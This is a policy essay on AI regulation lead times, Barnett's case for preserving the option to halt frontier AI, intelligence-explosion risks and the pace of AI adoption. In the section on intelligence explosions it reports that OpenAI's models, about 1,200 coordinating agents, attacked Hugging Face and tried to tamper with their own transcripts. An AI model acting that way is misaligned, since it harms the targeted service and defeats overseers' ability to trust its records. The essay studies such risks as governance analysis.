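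In the same survey, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Asked what would keep EU regulation up to date, the experts ranked enforcement resources above the Act's definition of AI and its way of classifying risks. The first round had only 22 people, two of them from industry, and they answered before any of the Act's duties applied. One respondent argued that law need not keep pace with technology, because regulation sets out the values that new technologies have to meet. That argument supports a general duty to assess risks better than it supports a rule tied to a particular amount of computing power.

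### One or two years for an American state

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks. A state senator introduced it on 7 January 2025, the legislature passed it on 13 September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*, just under a year after it was introduced.

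However, SB 53 built on earlier work. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes it as a pared-back successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 amid industry opposition. SB 53 also drew on a June 2025 report from a state working group. Legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, so California took almost two years to go from its first frontier AI bill to a law in force.

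New York's RAISE Act took about as long. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Most of them bring the law into line with California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after its introduction.

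Both governors wanted less regulation than their legislatures had passed. Newsom vetoed California's bill and Hochul negotiated amendments to New York's, and the disagreement delayed both states. Other states can now copy a finished text, which should shorten the drafting. New York still has work to do, because its law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

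The states acted faster than the EU partly because one legislature can agree sooner than 27 governments and a parliament. Their laws also required less. A company can publish a safety plan without waiting for a committee to write a technical standard. A state that wanted to license frontier models would need tests, examiners and an appeals process, and probably couldn't move as quickly as California did.

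State laws are also vulnerable. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override such laws. Anthropic prefers a federal law but had supported SB 53 because, as quoted in *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy*, "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI's Chris Lehane answered that a patchwork of state rules creates friction and duplication.

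An earlier California law shows how long a court challenge can last. In September 2022, Newsom signed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. A federal judge blocked the law a year later, before it took effect. After an appeal, the judge blocked it again in March 2025, two and a half years after the signing.

### Treaties take longer

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was quick for a treaty. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the layer. Governments began formal talks in January 1982 and agreed in March 1985 on a framework without binding limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments began negotiating binding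 limits in December 1986 and agreed on them within nine months. The first limits took effect in July 1989.

The last stage was fast because earlier talks had built a framework and scientists had found visible damage. Few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Companies would have no such substitute for frontier AI, and an agreement to halt it would require rivals to inspect each other's facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also depends on inspections, is a closer parallel. A working group in Geneva started work on it in 1980, countries began signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997.

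Experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues were pessimistic about an AI treaty. While 86% thought it desirable to have robust instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade, only 28% thought it likely.

The table does this subtraction for each case. The last column shows the latest a government could start a measure that took equally long and still have it in effect by the end of 2030.

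| Measure | Start | In effect | Lead time | Latest start for the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | About 17 years | About 2013 |
| Montreal Protocol | January 1982 | July 1989 | 7½ years | Mid-2023 |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | May 2024 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement against frontier developers | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | September 2025 |
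| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | February 2029 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | March 2029 |
| EU AI Omnibus | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months | April 2030 |

A measure begun in December 2026 that takes as long as the AI Act would not take effect by the end of 2030, though a state law or an amendment still could. These dates are optimistic, because a law may take effect before governments have the staff to carry it out. But a second attempt may be faster than the first if governments can reuse the earlier definitions and institutions.

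### What made emergency measures fast?

Governments have sometimes acted within days. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG the next day. The Fed could do this because Congress had given it emergency lending powers in 1932. The Treasury needed a new law to rescue the banks and sent Congress a three-page plan on 20 September. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised bill by 3 October.

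Congress approved the 2008 bank bailout to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the vote the Treasury had decided to buy shares in banks instead. The law gave it enough discretion to do so. An AI law could pass as quickly if it left nearly everything to an agency, but legislators would then have little idea what they were voting for.

Governments also moved fast in the pandemic. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction. Late that month, the US Congress approved payments to most households. Many households had the money by mid-April because the tax authority already held their bank details. The same law offered unemployment benefits to self-employed people, but states had to set up new systems to pay them, and many states took weeks longer.

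US regulators authorised their first COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The regulators used an emergency power that Congress had created in 2004. To save months, the government also paid manufacturers to produce doses before trials had finished, at the risk of wasting money on vaccines that failed.

Much of this speed came from work governments had done years earlier. They also had money to spend and a crisis that everyone could see. Money helps less with AI safety rules, which restrict companies rather than pay them, though it could fund more inspectors.

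Governments can also use existing powers quickly against AI companies. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used a 2016 EU regulation to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes. But this route covers only some of the harms, because a privacy regulator has no authority over whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

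The need for a visible crisis is a more serious limitation. In 2008 and 2020, governments acted after the harm had begun but could still limit the rest of it. An emergency law passed after an irreversible loss of control over AI would be too late. Smaller incidents might provide a warning first, as the attack on Hugging Face did, but governments cannot count on one serious enough to force action and mild enough to survive.

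### Is national law too slow for the shortest timelines?

The lead-time argument is a problem for people who expect the shortest timelines. If AI takes over AI research during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a national law proposed now would probably come too late. Even on SB 53's timetable, a bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect around January 2028. Advocates may also need years to build public support before anyone introduces a bill.

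It would follow that people with the shortest timelines should spend little effort on new laws. They should instead persuade the few frontier companies to adopt better safeguards, ask presidents and ministers to use executive powers, and press regulators to use existing laws. New laws and treaties would make more sense for people who expect AGI in the late 2030s. A 2027 forecast would therefore be a weak argument for legislation.

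The alternatives to legislation also have problems. In Ojanen and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. One said that AI companies had promised the UK early access to their models for testing and then not provided it. Executive action is fast but easy to undo. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used a 1950 law on defence production to make developers of the largest models report to the government, and gave officials 90 days to put this requirement into effect. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

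A better reply is that governments have already done much of the slow work. The European Commission has had the power to investigate frontier developers under the AI Act since August, so the EU does not need to spend another five years legislating first. It now needs enough staff to use that power, and hiring takes months rather than years. Short timelines are therefore a reason to staff and enforce the laws of 2024 and 2025 before writing new ones.

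A law can also change what companies do before anyone can enforce it. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant companies signed the code of practice during the year when the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models, and that they are implementing it. Signing a voluntary code is weak evidence of safer models, but it suggests that companies prepare for rules they expect regulators to enforce.

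Legislators can also prepare for a later emergency, as Congress did for bank lending in 1932 and for vaccines in 2004. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public institutions agree in advance on triggers, such as a new capability or a pattern of incidents, that would automatically tighten controls or suspend a system. Officials would then finish the slow process of agreeing before the danger was obvious. Nobody has tested the proposal. Putting such triggers into a new statute would take as long as any other legislation, but an agency that already has the authority could adopt them sooner.

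Even very short timelines leave some chance that superhuman AI will arrive later. A 60% chance of arrival in 2027 leaves a 40% chance that it arrives later or never, and a state law proposed now could be in force for most of the period after 2027. New legislation would be a waste of effort only for someone almost certain that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027.

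## What could governments lose the power to do by waiting?

One argument for urgency doesn't depend on knowing when transformative AI will arrive, and therefore how many years are left to legislate. Governments may someday want to restrain AI development, and several trends make that harder every year, whether superhuman AI arrives in 2027 or 2045. By this reasoning, governments should act now to protect their ability to restrain it, even if they never use that ability.

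Barnett makes the fullest case for this view in *The Closing Window*. The paper describes what a halt would require and examines which events would make those requirements impossible to meet, but it does not recommend an immediate halt.

### The regime Barnett wants to keep possible

The regime comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Barnett co-wrote with Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It restricts training because training is hard to hide. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run.

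The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train better ones at that scale.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them running at half speed would need about four years to reach the upper limit. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research and inspect one another. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

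Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. But governments that reject the treaty today might want it after a disaster, and Barnett asks whether it would still be possible then.

### How the option could disappear

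Barnett describes 15 pathways to losing the option, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Governments cannot find existing chips, or cannot track new ones | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Algorithms keep improving, or a new method needs far less computing power | Developers can train across many small clusters, or limits on research fail | |
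| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, its weights get out, or one that can operate on its own gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI, or power shifts among countries | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, or nobody will punish violations |

For now, chips are fairly easy to control because a few factories make nearly all of the best ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in a small number of large data centres. But smuggling is already substantial. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected.

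The central estimate of untracked chips is only about 3% of the world's stock, but Barnett argues that the absolute number matters more than the share, because a ban fails if the untracked chips are enough for one large training run. Running 660,000 H100s in one place at half speed would reach the draft treaty's upper limit in less than an hour.

Better algorithms weaken limits on training compute. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, a hundred times the limit. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then in just over four years a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit. If it falls 60-fold each year, the developer could do so in less than 14 months. Barnett cites both rates as estimates of past progress.

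The upper figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. It tracks the least computing power any model had needed to reach each level of ability, then takes a subjectively weighted average of the trends. Bengio and colleagues cite a much lower estimate of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold. Most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

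In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds a drop of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. At that rate, the hundredfold drop would take almost ten years. The higher estimates could still be right, because a developer trying to stay under a limit could also use better data.

The limits might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. A ban on large training runs would therefore make the next such advance harder to find. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also finds that many gains appear only at large scale. For very small models, progress may have cut the computing power needed by a factor of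 only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 over ten years. But the models in that comparison used about 10¹⁶ operations, a millionth of the draft treaty's lower limit, so the result is weak evidence about the clusters that inspectors would not inspect.

The third group of pathways is the hardest to undo. A trained model consists of numbers called weights. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions, so nobody could verify that every copy had been deleted. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor every machine that could run it, including small clusters.

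Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help develop another model that would, or could be modified to do either. A model may therefore qualify just by being very good at AI research. Companies have strong reasons to build such a model, and its danger is easier to overlook than that of a model that can design weapons.

The political pathways are more speculative. As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, restraint will become more disruptive, and investors who have paid for data centres will want the progress they were counting on. Barnett's regime would reduce the disruption by leaving existing models in use. Reliance on AI also may not build support for it, since, as Barnett accepts, people who lose their jobs to AI may well welcome restraint. It is therefore less certain that waiting would make restraint harder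 through the political pathways than through the technical ones.

### What an intelligence explosion would do to policy

An intelligence explosion would push events along several of these pathways at once. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what that would mean for governments. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

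In one calculation, AI takes over all AI research, the returns to research stay at the level seen in past data, and nothing else slows progress. AI would then be progressing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. The EU needed about eight months to pass its AI Omnibus, long enough at that speed for more than six years' worth of progress at today's pace. Governments' ability to act within weeks in an emergency would then be much less reassuring.

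Governments would have less time to prevent harms and society less time to adapt, though the effect would vary by field. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence. In biology, it might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

Human oversight could also weaken, because people who stop doing the research lose the chance, and eventually the skill, to notice problems. Chan and colleagues report that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. An intelligence explosion could upset the balance of power among states, companies and branches of government, which depends on none of them being able to vastly outthink the others.

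Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them when evidence appears. They would start by collecting better information, because current reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or fail to specify what companies must report. New rules could require companies to report, for example, what fraction of research contributions comes from AI and how they divide their research budgets between staff and computing power. Governments could also arrange with data centres to pause particular automated research projects. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse this power by slowing every company except its favourite.

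The explosion may not happen. Researchers have to test their ideas, and if the computing power those tests need grows in proportion to frontier training runs, better software alone could not sustain the explosion. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. AI might also become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. But even a smaller acceleration would leave less time to make policy. If AI progress only doubled in speed, the 23 months California took to go from its first frontier AI bill to a law in force would contain almost four years of progress at the old rate.

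Automated research would also undermine Barnett's regime directly. A government can limit what human researchers work on, partly because few people can advance the frontier. It would find it much harder to limit research by AI systems that anyone with the weights could run.

### Anthropic's proposal for a pause that rivals could check

Anthropic, a leading developer, asked for something similar on June 4, 2026. Its *When AI builds itself* states that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and safety research can catch up. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if there were a way to verify a pause and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

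Such a pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks this is harder than past arms control. Training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Earlier verification systems took decades to build, and Anthropic says "we don't have that long".

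A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would mostly change who leads. Its promise to pause therefore commits it to nothing until a verification system exists. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports doubts about the timing because the company had filed to go public a week earlier.

Goldstein supports the warning but considers the plan incomplete. It could not work without chip designers and manufacturers, and it never mentions China, which Goldstein thinks is unlikely to take part. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is designed to address both problems by tracking chips from the factory and making China a founding member, but it offers no evidence that China would agree.

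Rivals may have more reason to stop than people usually assume. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. Suppose one country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, it makes sense to race. But if the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so most governments would presumably hold back too. On these assumptions, verification helps a great deal, because each side mainly needs to know what the other is doing. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, acknowledges that verification helps much less if one leader thinks the danger is imaginary.

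### Are the first steps as cheap as Barnett suggests?

Barnett recommends five things that governments can do without halting anything:

1. Find and track existing AI chips, and fit new ones with location checks.
2. Keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places.
3. Develop reliable ways to monitor what chips are doing.
4. Track AI capabilities, through mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
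5. Begin diplomacy, above all between the United States and China.

Reporting and diplomacy are cheap enough. Location checks are the best test of the claim that the other measures are cheap enough too, because Congress is considering these checks and several groups have studied their cost. In the most promising design, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

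*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that software-based location verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later paper, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is less optimistic. It concluded in September 2026 that location checks would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

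The chip industry's trade group called the mandates in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Foster's account makes the trade group's doubts less convincing.

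The Chip Security Act is milder than the measure Barnett wants. The bill rules out requiring kill switches or any mechanism that would impair a chip, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, whereas Barnett wants chips that stop working unless they can prove where they are. Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches, and foreign customers would have good reason to worry about them. The engineering professor John Villasenor warned in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that even mandatory location tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership. If buyers turned to other suppliers, manufacturing would also become less concentrated, which is one of the things Barnett wants to prevent.

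Under Barnett's limits on chip sales to small buyers, a university or a start-up would have to rent computing power from a large cloud company. As Barnett argues, this would preserve access, but it would also give a few companies more control over who may use AI and at what price. Some customers would hardly notice the change, but it might be expensive for a hospital that must keep patient data on its own machines.

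The pathways that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse all involve better methods or dangerous models, yet three of the five recommendations concern chips. A government could adopt all five and still fail to stop a company from training a model that nobody can verifiably delete. The best reply is that reporting would reveal the danger in time to stop the training. But the government would then have to order a halt, which would have serious drawbacks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its position argues that humanity should build an "off switch" and then probably use it. A legislator who wants the switch but would never use it would get less protection than Barnett's argument suggests.

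### How can a government act on a limit it cannot see?

Barnett cannot say where the points of no return are, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell that a model could by itself set off dangerous AI development. Governments may not learn that they have passed one until afterwards. But somebody could have given the same advice, to act early, in 2016 and could give it again in 2036.

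The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection, asking why anyone would design controls "before we know much about those failure modes" (quoted in Reason, 2023). One can always imagine that today is the last day to prevent a disaster. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, also thinks we know too little, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects the main scientific disputes to remain open until it is too late to change course.

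Hanson's objection is strong against detailed rules for AI systems that do not exist yet, but weaker against a register of chips, which would be useful whether the danger turned out to be a rogue model, a terrorist or a hostile state.

The argument doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives, but it does depend on how quickly governments are losing the option to act. If they have a 10% chance of losing it each year, they have a 27% chance of losing it within three years. If the yearly chance is 1%, the three-year chance is about 3%, and they probably have time to study the problem first. A steady yearly chance would justify acting in any year, but only if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

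For AI chips, the effect of delay can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. If the total stock grows at the same pace, postponing location checks on new chips by nine months roughly doubles the computing power in chips that lack them. The delay could easily be longer, since the Chip Security Act would allow up to a year after enactment before any checks became mandatory, which Rehman (2026) criticizes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

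Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. They all show improvement, but the range is too wide to plan by. Nobody has a rate for dangerous models or public dependence. Barnett's argument is therefore most convincing about tracking new chips, and it depends mainly on judgement for the pathways that would do the most permanent damage.

### Have some options already gone?

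Anyone can already download models above the draft treaty's upper limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, and no government can recall them. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are probably in China. METR thought that Anthropic's models from July 2026 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If one of those models counts as catastrophically dangerous under Barnett's broad definition, a full regime would already have to monitor the running of models as well as limit training.

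A defender can answer that even partial restraint would gain time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years. Carlsmith likewise thinks that limited or temporary success could matter a lot. Restraint would not make the models already in circulation harmless, but it could still prevent the training of more capable ones.

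If governments gradually lose the power to restrain AI, they are less bound by a deadline. They would lose part of that power by waiting a year, and they can weigh that loss against what they would learn in that time. If they could lose it all at once, when a company trains one particular model, waiting is far more dangerous, and they would have little warning.

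## Does slow adoption of AI give governments more time?

Earlier technologies took decades after their invention to change the economy. If AI is similar, when a company first builds a very capable system matters less than forecasters suggest, and ordinary lawmaking may be fast enough. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

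### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. A method is a technique, such as the large language model. An application is a product built on a method, such as software that checks contracts. Adoption happens when people use the product and change how they work to suit it. Most AI news is about methods, but the economy changes only with adoption.

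Factors such as the cost of computing power and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas also limit progress in AI methods. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on these limits because they think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Applications develop more slowly because many of them have to learn in places where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. This took over two decades because developers couldn't safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had been shown to be safe. Much of what people in an organisation know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in every industry and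 sometimes in every firm.

Adoption is even slower, especially where errors hurt people. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the disease. Regulators are meant to catch such errors, which takes time.

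Even without safety concerns, organisations change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping steam for electric power. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast from this history that AI will transform the economy over decades. They call this the median outcome but give no probabilities, so it is hard to say how much evidence would prove them wrong.

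Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they did not mean that AI was trivial or predictable. They argued that powerful technologies often have social effects that nobody foresees, and that AI companions had already surprised most observers. They noted that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI had been very accurate on the technology but mostly wrong on its social effects. Slow change may therefore give governments more time to react, but they may still be unable to predict the effects they will have to deal with.

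In the same post, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their core argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so governments have many chances to intervene after a new ability appears and before it has effects. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### The reply from the *AI 2027* team

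The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply disputes six of the essay's theses. Three of them concern speed: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that society doesn't need to prepare yet for distant risks.

The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. One study found that 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another found that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Not all companies are careful either. In 2025, the social network X released an update that led its chatbot to call itself "MechaHitler". X took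 the chatbot offline briefly, and millions of people continued to ask it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures show who has tried a tool but little about how people use it. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. This is a fair correction to the statistics, but it does not address the point about aggressive adopters.

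The group also argues that a few adopters matter far more than the rest. In its scenario these are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies know how to use their own models, face little regulation and can start using a model the day it is ready. The essay offers little reply to this, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis and think the speed of AI research has little direct effect on harm.

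The group thinks the speed limits depend on data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed cannot be an inherent requirement. One commenter on the post objected that people may learn such skills quickly because evolution has already given them most of the necessary abilities. A new motorcyclist, for example, steers correctly through a corner without being told how. If the commenter is right, AI could not match a teenager just by learning more from each example.

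Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment of self-improvement. The group agrees that the change will be continuous but expects it to be extremely steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

The remaining dispute is about distant risks. Narayanan and Kapoor see no use in planning for what comes after their scenario, which they compare to planning for computers at the start of the industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project replies that even a crisis 50 years away would deserve some easy preparation, and cites the national debt, unaffordable housing and antibiotic resistance as problems that past generations should have tackled earlier. That reply, like Toner's observation about "long" timelines, supports starting early but not hurrying.

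In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* writers published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agree that AI will spread gradually until somebody builds "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best humans and does nearly everything faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy it within a decade, the result will not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen, because they think a laboratory cannot build strong AGI without prolonged feedback from the real world. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

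Both camps therefore predicted the slow adoption seen in 2026. It cannot show which camp is right about strong AGI, but it is evidence of how much disruption weaker AI causes.

### How far had AI spread by late 2026?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, half of businesses will use AI by late 2029. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports a higher share, 40.7%, among firms with at least 250 staff. Willison also notes that the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so charts that join the old and new figures exaggerate the growth.

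Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in cautious, regulated fields such as health care, yet the share of health care providers using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, a larger increase than average. The survey does not show whether these providers use AI to diagnose patients or to write letters, so this is only weak evidence against the prediction.

Data on how intensively people use AI better support the view that adoption is slow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

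*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a Census Bureau survey that asked businesses whether AI had changed how many people they employ. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said AI had increased their workforce and 2.6% said it had reduced it. Two years later, after the use of AI had about doubled, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. National figures also looked ordinary in May 2026, when *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) noted that unemployment was under 5% and that even radiologists' employment and wages were rising.

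These surveys can miss some of AI's uses and effects. Managers may not know what their staff do with a chatbot, and a firm that never hires a trainee may not count that as a job lost to AI. The firms' answers on employment also date from early 2026 at the latest, before most of that year's AI progress.

Young workers are the most likely exception. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported finding no widespread displacement. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, a wider gap than in the earlier version of the study. The gap alone does not show how much AI contributed, because employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer young people for those jobs.

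Software is a useful test because AI adoption has gone furthest there. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. Teams release software moderately faster, but they still need people to do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. A year earlier, people had expected this level of adoption to increase output enormously and make programmers obsolete. If other professions are similar, even complete adoption will not transform them immediately.

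Not all economists find this reassuring. In July 2026, over 200 of them, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent preparation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes their warning that AI could cause a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution in much less time. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, compared economists' position to driving in fog. The statement is about AI far more powerful than today's, so surveys of today's firms do not refute it. But the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their own firms by only 0.7% over three years. If they are even roughly right, governments will have warning of job losses.

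### Where effects came fast

Cybersecurity is different because developers and attackers can use AI before most businesses adopt it. A model that finds flaws in software helps developers repair them and attackers exploit them.

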